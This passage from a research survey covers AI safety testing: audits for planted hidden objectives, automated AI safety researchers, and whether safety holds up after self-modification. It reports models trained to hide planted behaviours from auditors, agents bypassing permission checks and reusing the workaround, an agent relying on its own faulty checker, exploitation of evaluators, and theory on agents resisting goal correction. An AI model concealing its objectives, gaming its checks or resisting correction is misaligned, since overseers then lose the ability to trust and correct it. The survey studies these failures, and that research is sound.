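### Searching for hidden objectives

If a system's behaviour can mislead testers, they may learn more by examining the numbers inside it as it works. Researchers can test such methods by deliberately giving a model a flaw and seeing whether someone else can find it. This also gives them the number missing from the probability formula, the share of bad systems that a test catches.

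Marks and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Teams searched for an objective that researchers had planted in a model. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), such auditing games have become a prominent way to measure how useful these tools for looking inside a model are. The auditor is now often another AI system, so the game can be repeated many times.

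In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted the behaviour in half the models by training on example conversations, and in the other half by training on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

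The investigator found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. This tool did not look inside the suspect model, but used a second AI model to write many different opening passages for it to continue.

Tools that did look inside the models were less useful. On the easier group of models trained on documents, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool changed the model's internal activity in a way that should have made it more honest, but the investigator's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes neglected the tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to see what the evidence meant.

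The best result, 58%, is close to the 60% in the earlier example. If a developer started with a 20% probability that a model was unsafe, and an audit that catches 58% of unsafe models found nothing, the probability would fall to between 9% and 10%. If the audit used only ordinary conversation, the probability would fall to about 14%. Both figures assume that the audit never flags a safe model as unsafe. The success rates don't test this assumption, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew it was looking for one.

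The experiment also gives some support for using several tests. In ordinary conversation, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read conversations collected by Petri, another automated auditor, it found the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. A developer would probably catch more by running both audits than by running either alone.

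In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), an AI auditor looked for planted biases, and its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias. That is discouraging, because developers most need help finding the biases that a model never mentions. *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026) reports that what an automated auditor brings out of a model can also depend on the background information the auditor receives, so two developers could audit the same model and get different results.

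It is also unclear how far results on planted flaws apply to flaws that develop on their own. *Would this change your answer?* warns that researchers plant these behaviours with narrow training, and that results can vary greatly with the training method. In AuditBench, for example, the best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours planted with documents, but on the most difficult models trained with conversations it was hardly better than ordinary questioning. A flaw that arises during a model's main training might be easier or much harder to find than either kind.

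Developers could get better evidence from their own records. When a released model turns out to have a flaw that nobody planted, they can check whether the audit before release had found it. Over many models, they could calculate how often audits catch such flaws, though only for flaws that are eventually discovered.

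## Assigning safety work to AI systems during the window

The investigator that searched for planted flaws in AuditBench was an AI system, so AI already helps check other AI. The second half of the testing-window proposal would take this much further by having developers give limited systems tasks whose results make later, stronger systems safer. Early versions of the idea required much more of those limited systems than later versions do.

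### From proofs to automated researchers

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that developers start with limited AI systems that they had proved safe. Those systems would help build less limited successors and write the proofs that the successors were safe, much as ancient builders used a wooden form to support a stone arch until it could stand alone. His "scaffolding" is this series of systems, not the software around a model. He wanted limits because, as he argued in *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, systems that act rationally tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves.

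Proofs have a big advantage here because a simple program can check them no matter who wrote them. But nobody knows how to state "this model is safe" as a theorem about billions of weights, let alone prove it. Later plans mostly rely on tests instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does for changes to code.

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), Yudkowsky described restricting an AI to short-term goals chosen by its users, rather than having it make long-term plans of its own. According to *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the alignment reference website Arbital, such a system can finish each task with limited effort, can ask its users questions along the way, and needs no more power than its tasks require. The article claims only that this approach might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that a system that follows orders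 will tempt its users to misuse it for as long as they have it.

One version of this design fits the testing window especially well. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that gets its strength from massive computing power, runs on algorithms that people understand, and does not extensively modify itself. Its builders watch its work continuously and give up any gains from self-improvement. Nobody knows whether such a system could stay ahead of less cautious rivals.

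Telling the system not to modify itself may not be enough. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, so they invented calculators. An AI that can't change how it thinks might build outside tools that think the way it would prefer. Current models' weights stay fixed while they work, but nobody fully understands the algorithms those weights carry out.

In July 2023 OpenAI started a research programme called Superalignment. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it at scale to align much more capable systems. OpenAI promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to reach this goal within four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that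 safety had come second to products. The programme ended too early to show whether the plan could work.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith generalized the idea in his essay *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes two competing feedback loops, one in which AI makes AI more capable and one in which AI makes people better at keeping it safe. He hopes developers can spend as long as possible in a "sweet spot", where AI systems can help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower people, given the precautions in place. This period is similar to the testing window, but the testing window closes when progress gets too fast for testing, which could happen before any system can overpower people. Carlsmith also counts helping people slow AI development as safety work, for example by finding better ways to verify an agreement to slow down.

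### Choosing the tasks

A task suits a limited system if people can check the result, the system can do the task without changing itself, and the result helps safety more than capability.

LessWrong's *Relevant limited AI* describes an extreme example of a checkable task, in which an AI may produce only proofs of theorems that people give it. A simple program checks each proof, returns a 1 or a 0, and deletes the proof, so the AI has almost no way to influence anyone. It is hard to find a system this limited that could still help prevent a catastrophe, because a single yes or no is useful only to people who already know which theorem matters.

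An AI system can often do safety work without modifying itself, because it can experiment on a different model. But if the system rewrote its own scaffold to get better at safety research, earlier tests of it could become out of date, even though the change had a good purpose.

The condition about capability is the hardest to apply. A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and a better product. A program that searches for training methods to raise a safety score could also raise almost any other score. Developers can't easily avoid this problem by building an AI that is good only at safety research. As Yudkowsky explains in *Limited AGI*, a system can often derive an ability in one field from more general abilities.

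The table applies the three conditions to some possible tasks.

| Task | Can people check the result? | Does the system change itself? | Does it help safety more than capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding requests that make another model misbehave | Yes, by trying them | No | Mostly |
| Training another model out of a known fault | Largely, with tests hidden from the researcher | No | Usually |
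| Making training cheaper | Yes | No, but it speeds up work on successors | No |
| Rewriting its own scaffold for safety research | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Judging whether all the evidence shows that a successor is safe | Not reliably | No | Yes |

Unfortunately, the last task is the one that developers most need someone to do well.

### Whether safety research keeps pace

AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up capability research, which shortens the window. Suppose the window would last L months if AI helped with neither. If AI makes capability research c times as fast, the window closes after L/c months. If it makes safety research s times as fast, people get

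L × s/c

months' worth of safety research, measured at the old pace.

Suppose the window would last 24 months without AI help, but AI speeds up development by a factor of c = 2, so it closes after 12. If AI also speeds up safety research by a factor of s = 3, those 12 months yield 36 months' worth of safety research. If s is 1.5, they yield only 18, less than the 24 that people would have done without AI. AI help therefore increases the total safety research done before the window closes only if s is greater than c. c = 2 is realistic, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before.

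Commenters on Arbital's article disagreed, in effect, about the value of s. One expected AI systems that design other AI systems to help "not at all" with alignment, citing Eurisko, an early program that managed some self-improvement but whose creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle all the problems of control. In that case s would be 1, and a 24-month window with c = 2 would yield 12 months' worth of safety research. Another replied that if alignment is merely harder than capability, AI speeds up the whole race. That corresponds to s = c, which keeps the total at 24 months.

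The same participant thought the likeliest gap was in checking. Researchers can test by experiment whether a model has become more capable, but they may have to ask a person whether an alignment method is any good. This would hold s down without reducing it to 1. For example, suppose that half of safety research consists of judgements that only people can make, and AI does the other half ten times as fast. Then

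s = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

With c = 2, the 24-month window yields about 22 months' worth of research, a small loss. But if capability research became ten times as fast while people still had to make the same judgements, the window would yield less than five months' worth. Speeding up the automated half further would barely help, because s can't go above 2 until people find a faster way to make or check the judgements.

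A company can change both s and c, because its safety and capability researchers compete for the same chips. If moving some chips to safety raised s from 1.5 to 2 and lowered c from 2 to 1.5, the window would yield 32 months' worth of safety research instead of 18. Breaking a promise of computing power for safety research, as Leike complained about, could therefore reduce how much of that research gets done in the window.

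The formula counts every month of safety research equally, even though some experiments need strong models that don't exist yet and others take a long time. For example, AI can't do much to shorten a study of how a model behaves over several weeks of work.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence that s could be high comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, made-up facts, seeking power, and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods and sharing their results. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip and could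 not simply copy a stronger model's behaviour.

A separate program scored every method on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so it dropped to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The AI researchers never saw the test questions, and they didn't know that each fault had one additional benchmark.

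The top-ranked method beat the original model on this hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the fault in longer conversations run by Petri, the automated auditor. The improvement didn't carry over when the researchers optimised for only one benchmark, so it mattered that people had chosen several different ones.

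Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The AI researchers overtook the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AI researchers, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflected luck. Better evidence of the AI researchers' ability is that 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs without one. A monitor caught rule-breaking in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, and none of those attempts became a reported result.

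A smaller experiment came closer to the plan of using one model to make a stronger one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on Petri's measure of alignment, against 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. This time, however, the search optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The score also covers only the same ten faults.

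Zheng and colleagues built ReSI, the system that repeatedly looks for weaknesses in a model and trains them away, with a much older AI researcher. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to choose among options that people had laid out. Much of the protection came from the fixed rule for accepting an update, which compared each candidate's handling of instructions and harmless requests with the original model's. This kept small losses from building up from round to round.

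The loop accepted one to three updates per model and stopped when no further candidate passed. The success rate of an attack not used in training fell from 80.5% to 17.0% on a Qwen model, but only from 64.8% to 43.4% on a model called Safin-1. The rule did not prevent losses in abilities it didn't measure, and a Ministral model lost about five percentage points on graduate-level science questions.

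AI agents do much worse at research when nobody gives them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

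Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the colleagues who had made predictions beforehand. But the agents dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

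Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

Chen's AI researchers and Kirgis's agents ran on the same model, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model's general ability. Claude Opus 4.8 could search through methods faster and more cheaply than people when people had already decided what to measure, but it failed when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Safety research needs both kinds of work, so for now s is likely to be high for part of it and close to 1 for the rest. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may come to improve more slowly than capability, because harder faults may appear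 only after days of work, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

### Trusting the researcher

The obvious objection is that the plan is circular. Developers want help from AI because they can't tell whether the next system will be safe. But to rely on that help, they must first know that the AI giving it is trustworthy, and establishing that would already solve much of the problem.

Conitzer makes a version of this objection in his remark about the last alignment work people do. He argues that if people build a fully automated alignment researcher, start rapid self-improvement and step back, the combined system is either aligned at that moment or it isn't, and nobody will be there to correct it. Keeping a person in the loop may not help much. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk, and asks whether the judge will ever go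 against the label. He still thinks automated alignment research would be better than nothing if self-improvement went ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

People can break the circle wherever they can check a result without trusting its source. They can check a proof, for example, even if the mathematician who wrote it is dishonest. Similarly, developers don't need to know why an AI system proposed a training method if they can run the method themselves, on a model they control, and score it with tests the system has never seen. Conitzer's objection applies to full automation, not to this kind of work. But each check takes human time, which lowers s. People also can't hand over the choice of checks in the same way, because the checks themselves have to be right.

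*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), examines the use of AI for safety tasks that people can't check. It considers a plan in which one generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. That generation then does the same for its successor. People do less of the work each time, until their role is like that of a funding body judging the results of a grant.

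They argue that the plan could fail even if none of the AI researchers is scheming. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI researchers may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments forced them to give up the idea. But a company that wrongly concludes its new model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

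This strengthens the circularity objection in one respect. Even if developers could be sure that an AI system doing safety research was honest, they would still have to find out whether its conclusions were right.

People can also make errors when they combine studies that are individually sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and it then passes ten studies. A safe model would always pass, and a scheming one would pass each study half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose that all ten share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model would pass every study. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 80, roughly fifty times higher.

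AI systems doing research are more likely to share assumptions, because many of them may be copies of the same model. In the Anthropic experiments, 98% of the methods proposed to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) used the same basic technique. This similarity does no harm when a hidden test decides which method works, but it matters much more when the copies are supposed to give separate opinions on whether a new model is safe.

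Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to make AI reliable at such judgements, and neither is ready. Developers could train AI on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it does if they can't check the AI's answers on the harder task. Or they could divide a hard judgement into easier questions, for instance by having two AI systems debate the weakest point in an argument. Experts will still disagree on some of those questions, and current methods don't provide a way to combine answers that share the same uncertainty.

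Developers can at least measure how good their own checking is while the window is open. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. Developers could also give AI researchers questions that people have already answered in work too recent for the AI to have seen, much as Kirgis and colleagues did. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the developer has good reason not to let an AI judge whether its successor is safe, however well the AI does on scored tasks.

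## Whether a test result survives self-modification

A safety test covers one version of an AI system. If the system then rewrites its scaffold, adds to its memory, trains on its own notes or helps build a successor, the result may no longer apply. Repeating every test after every change would solve this, but developers may not have time. Researchers have therefore looked for reasons to expect that some properties, above all a system's goals, will stay the same even if nobody checks.

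### Why a system might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro gave the best-known reason to expect capable AI systems to protect their goals from change. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent judges the alteration by its current goals. Its altered self would destroy the books it wants to preserve, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

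Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes this tendency a strict rule. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine can rewrite its goals only if it first proves the rewrite useful "according to the present utility function". A utility function gives each possible course of events a number, which is higher for those the system prefers. If the rule worked, developers could check the goals once and rely on them through every rewrite.

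### Why proof is not enough

An agent has difficulty proving that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). It arises when an agent uses a fixed set of axioms and rules, called T, to prove that each action is safe before taking it, and wants to build a successor that follows the same policy and also uses T.

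1. The agent must prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't work out all those actions in advance. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each one is safe.
3. To get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", the agent needs the principle that whatever T proves is true.
4. The agent reasons in T, so it has to prove this principle within T.
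5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, gets in the way. If T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can already prove X.

Therefore, if T could prove the principle for every X, it could prove every statement, including that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker set of axioms, because the agent's own axioms can be strong enough to show that the successor's proofs are sound. But that successor can trust only a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle, none of which fully satisfied them.

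The obstacle applies only to an agent that requires proof, so it doesn't stop people from testing AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids it by relying on tests instead, so every change carries some risk of error.

### When an agent has no reason to change its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when Omohundro's argument holds. At each step, their imaginary agent chooses an action in the world and can replace its policy (its rule for picking actions) or its utility function with any other. Which changes it makes depends on how it evaluates the future.

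| Type of agent | Which goals it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change will affect its actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Not necessarily | It wants goals that are trivially easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | No | It doesn't care either way and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Yes | It makes only harmless changes |

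Suppose an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because it will then rate every future as perfect. A realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, so it doesn't use the bug. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will be just as good when judged by its original goals.

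Under this result, the agent would protect a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one, so it would resist designers who tried to correct it. It might also stop itself from learning or exploring. The theorem covers only the agent's goals, not the information it receives, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption. Their agent discounts the future, which means that a reward one step away counts only γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is less than 1. It also makes small mistakes, which cost it at most ε in total, measured from the start. After t steps, the most it can be losing through changes to itself is

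min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

For example, let γ be 0.9, let ε be 0.01, and let the agent earn at most 1 per step. The most it can earn from any point on, after discounting, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A change that reduces the agent's earnings by 1 in 50 steps' time counts as a loss of only about 0.005 now, so the agent may accept it and stay within its error limit. The worst possible loss grows by 11% with each step and reaches the full 10 after about 66 steps. An agent that makes the same small error at each step but cannot modify itself would never lose more than 0.01.

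If the agent instead always chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs or too little patience, self-modification doesn't make the loss worse. With the same γ, an error of 0.01 per step in the agent's utility function makes it lose at most 0.2 out of 10, however often it modifies itself. Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case, with unlimited self-modification and nobody to correct the agent, and they don't claim that real agents would do so badly. But their result means that nearly perfect behaviour before self-modification doesn't guarantee anything about how the system will behave afterwards.

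These theorems describe today's systems only loosely. A language model has no explicit utility function, and training software or a selection rule usually decides which changes to keep. For now, experiments are a better guide to whether a system stays safe after modifying itself.

### What happened to agents that changed

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety of AI agents before and after several kinds of self-modification. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. In another, software spent 20 rounds searching for the best sequence of steps for solving programming problems. Neither experiment changed the model's weights. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful software, and later tested whether adding a short instruction would restore safety.

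| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Harmful result | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new sequence of steps, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and picked the best. This improved ordinary programs, but when given a harmful request, the agent tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous. The memory result is more worrying, because that agent had refused almost all harmful requests at first. The developer's original score no longer described the agent, although the comparison can't show whether particular lessons caused the drop or whether any large amount of coding advice in the prompt would have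 done the same.

Changes to the weights also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues found this in every model they tested that had trained on programming tasks of its own making, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. For one model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training.

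The decline was gradual in self-training but sudden in one of the memory experiments. A simulated customer service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began to give refunds too freely. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, but it shows why a good result at round 50 does not reliably predict safety at round 60, even when the only change is a new entry in memory.

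### Flaws that pass to a successor

A successor can inherit a trait through training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. The same method passed on harmful tendencies, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

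*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general this effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but the claim is hard to check there because the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning. If the claim is right, developers may be able to avoid the problem by training differently. Otherwise, inspecting the training data won't be enough, particularly for systems like SEAL that train on their own notes.

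A flaw can also spread more openly. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe two coding agents that get past a permission check to finish a task. One keeps no record of how it did so. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, scores well with it and uses it again, and a later model trained on that work may learn the same habit. This survey lists six ways in which safety can decline over repeated changes:

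- The system's priorities shift.
- Errors build on earlier errors.
- False or biased information enters its memory.
- Safety limits weaken.
- The standard for judging changes becomes distorted.
- Flaws pass to later systems.

Gong and colleagues also caution that many of the studies they cite show a failure after one change, not a decline over many changes. They add that a model and its successor may share a flaw because both got it from the same source, not because the successor inherited it.

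### Agents that check their own work

Judging changes becomes harder if the system also writes the tests. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models practise controlling robots. During one simulated run without an outside judge, an agent wrote its own program to check whether the robot had put an object in the right place. The agent tuned this checker on sixteen attempts, only three of which had failed. Nothing had moved in those three, so the agent tuned the checker without any example of a failure in which something did move.

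The checker later passed 699 attempts and was wrong about 637 of them (91%). Because a pass ended the attempt, the robot stopped trying in those cases. The agent then recorded the checker's verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session relied on it. The run's final success rate was 4.6%, while two runs without this checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Runs with the same set-up often differ widely, so the checker may not explain the whole gap, but its error rate alone shows that it was unreliable.

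Physical robots had a related problem. In each of six practice runs, an agent achieved ten successes in a row. A person then set up ten new scenes for each of the resulting programs. Only one program succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in four each. During practice, the agents had reset the scenes themselves and had rarely set up a hard starting position.

A system's checks on its own work can still be useful when they find something wrong. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their finished work almost every time, and on average about 93% of the errors they reported were real, but they missed many others. A developer should therefore give a reported failure much more weight than a reported success.

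### How small risks add up

Suppose that each change preserves a safety property with probability p, that the changes are independent, and that the property never returns once lost. The probability that it survives n changes is

p^n.

If a property survives each change with probability 0.99, it survives 10 changes with probability 0.90, 50 with probability 0.61 and 100 with probability 0.37. To be 95% sure that it survives 100 changes, a developer needs the probability per change to be about 0.9995, or one failure in roughly 2,000 changes. By the 3/n rule for clean trials, establishing that with 95% confidence would take nearly 6,000 changes without a failure. Few systems will have a record that long, and the changes in it would have to resemble future ones.

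The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. A later change may repair what an earlier one broke, as safety training partly did in Shao and colleagues' study. But one bad change can make others more likely, for instance by damaging the part of the system that judges changes. The formula also treats every change as equally dangerous, but one large jump in ability could be riskier than a hundred small edits.

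### The sharp left turn

Soares argues that such a jump is the central difficulty. In a 2022 LessWrong post, he predicted that an AI system's abilities would at some point start to carry over to many new areas, but the methods that had kept it aligned would not. He called this the sharp left turn. As in some treacherous turns, the system's good behaviour in earlier tests may have been real rather than pretended, but dependent on conditions that no longer hold.

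Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced minds that could later do physics and build rockets. But people did not come to value having descendants above all else, and they invented contraception. He thinks the difference arises because plans that rely on mistaken beliefs fail. This corrects the beliefs, so many different minds end up with similar skills, but nothing corrects a system's goals in the same way.

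Quintin Pope's *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) disputes the analogy between human evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, through genes, while people did most of their learning within their own lifetimes. Human abilities took off because people could pass knowledge on to the next generation, which earlier species had barely done. AI developers train a model's behaviour directly, and models already learn from humanity's accumulated knowledge, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar sudden jump in AI abilities. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment may even generalise further than capability, because judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about.

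In 2022 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues separated the prediction into three claims: that abilities will generalise quickly and widely, that alignment methods which worked before will then fail, and that people won't be able to step in. Shao and colleagues found that safety can decline while performance improves, which fits part of the second claim. But their agents improved at particular tasks rather than suddenly becoming capable of everything.

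Pope's criticism weakens the case for expecting a sharp turn, but doesn't show that alignment will carry over. He is most persuasive about ordinary training, in which developers choose what to reward, and less so about a system that sets its own tasks and judges its own answers, because people shape its behaviour much less directly. Developers can prepare for a jump by saving copies of a model at intervals and testing them while training is still under way. This helps only if several copies are saved during the jump and the developer pauses training when the results change.

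### Testing again after every change

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Bas Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed educating a self-improving system much as people educate a child. The system would start small and grow through many minor additions, which it would keep or drop according to experience. Its teachers would control what it learned and test how well it had understood each lesson before giving it harder ones. Schmidhuber had required proof instead of tests when he described the Gödel machine thirteen years earlier.

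The plan depends on the system growing in small, separate pieces. Training a language model can change billions of weights at once, so testers can't examine only the new part. Tests of what a system understands also don't measure how it is disposed to act. The more general idea of testing a system repeatedly as it grows also applies to current AI systems.

The simplest approach is to put an evaluator outside the system's control and keep a change only if the new version passes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which one AI agent revised the software around another that controlled a simulated robot. The robot got worse within a few rounds when the researchers accepted every revision, but its success rate rose from 51% to 67% when they accepted only revisions that beat the current version.

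Suppose again, as in the compounding example, that each proposed change has a 1% chance of destroying the property, and that the developer undoes every change the evaluator catches. If the evaluator catches 58% of harmful changes, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, the risk per change falls to 0.42%. If it catches 90%, the risk falls to 0.1%. The table gives the probability that the property survives.

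| Proposed changes | No retesting | Evaluator catches 58% | Evaluator catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

These figures are too optimistic if the evaluator consistently misses some kinds of harm. A system that proposes thousands of changes and keeps those that score best will tend to accumulate those harms. Luo and colleagues mention a simulated robot that went through 123 rounds in which its changes kept passing their tests, yet it never managed the task it was meant to learn, partly because it had learned to exploit the evaluator's errors.

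The evaluator also becomes less useful if the developer never updates it, because it may still detect the crude failures of an early version but miss the subtler ones of a stronger system. But if the system helps update the evaluator, the system influences the standard used to judge it.

A developer can reduce this danger by judging the evaluator against something the system doesn't control. *Veritas* (2026) describes software that writes programs to check the work of AI agents. In each of 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed an edit to this software. The researchers kept an edit only if the resulting checks agreed better with official verdicts on held-out tasks, and four edits met that standard. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared automatic checkers with a separate reference evaluation on 450 simple tasks and found that the checkers made 76 errors. Its repair process fixed 68 of them,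 which raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%.

This works because the correct result of each programming task is already known. There is no such answer key for whether a new model would abuse an opportunity it has never had. As a partial substitute, a developer could plant known flaws in copies of the new version and check that the old evaluator still finds them before relying on it.

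Strict tests can also slow progress. Luo and colleagues describe an artificial task in which a very cautious rule rejected every proposed change, while a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, accepting every change produced better learning than either rule. But testing does not always slow progress. *VERSE* (2026) ran the same self-improving optimiser with and without a tool for trying its edits on real tasks. Without the tool, the optimiser eventually discarded its edits. With it, the optimiser found better ways of testing them.

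Restoring the earlier software after a bad change can't repair an object that a robot has crushed or recall a message that an agent has sent, so the developer has to restrict what a new version can do until it has passed testing. Comparing every version with the original, as ReSI does, also keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed.

Developers can save time by recording which parts of the system each test result depends on. Luo and colleagues recommend marking a safety check as out of date whenever one of those parts changes. A new file viewer might then require only a few tests, while even a small new memory entry would require more if it affects how an agent treats customers. New weights can affect almost anything the model does, so nearly every earlier result goes out of date and the developer needs to run a full round of tests.

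## Rules that make testing a condition for going further

A full round of tests can take a developer weeks while its rivals keep working, so whether developers stop to test depends partly on rules. To work, a rule needs a trigger, a test, a consequence for failing and someone with the authority to judge the result. Most existing rules lack at least one of these.

### Company thresholds

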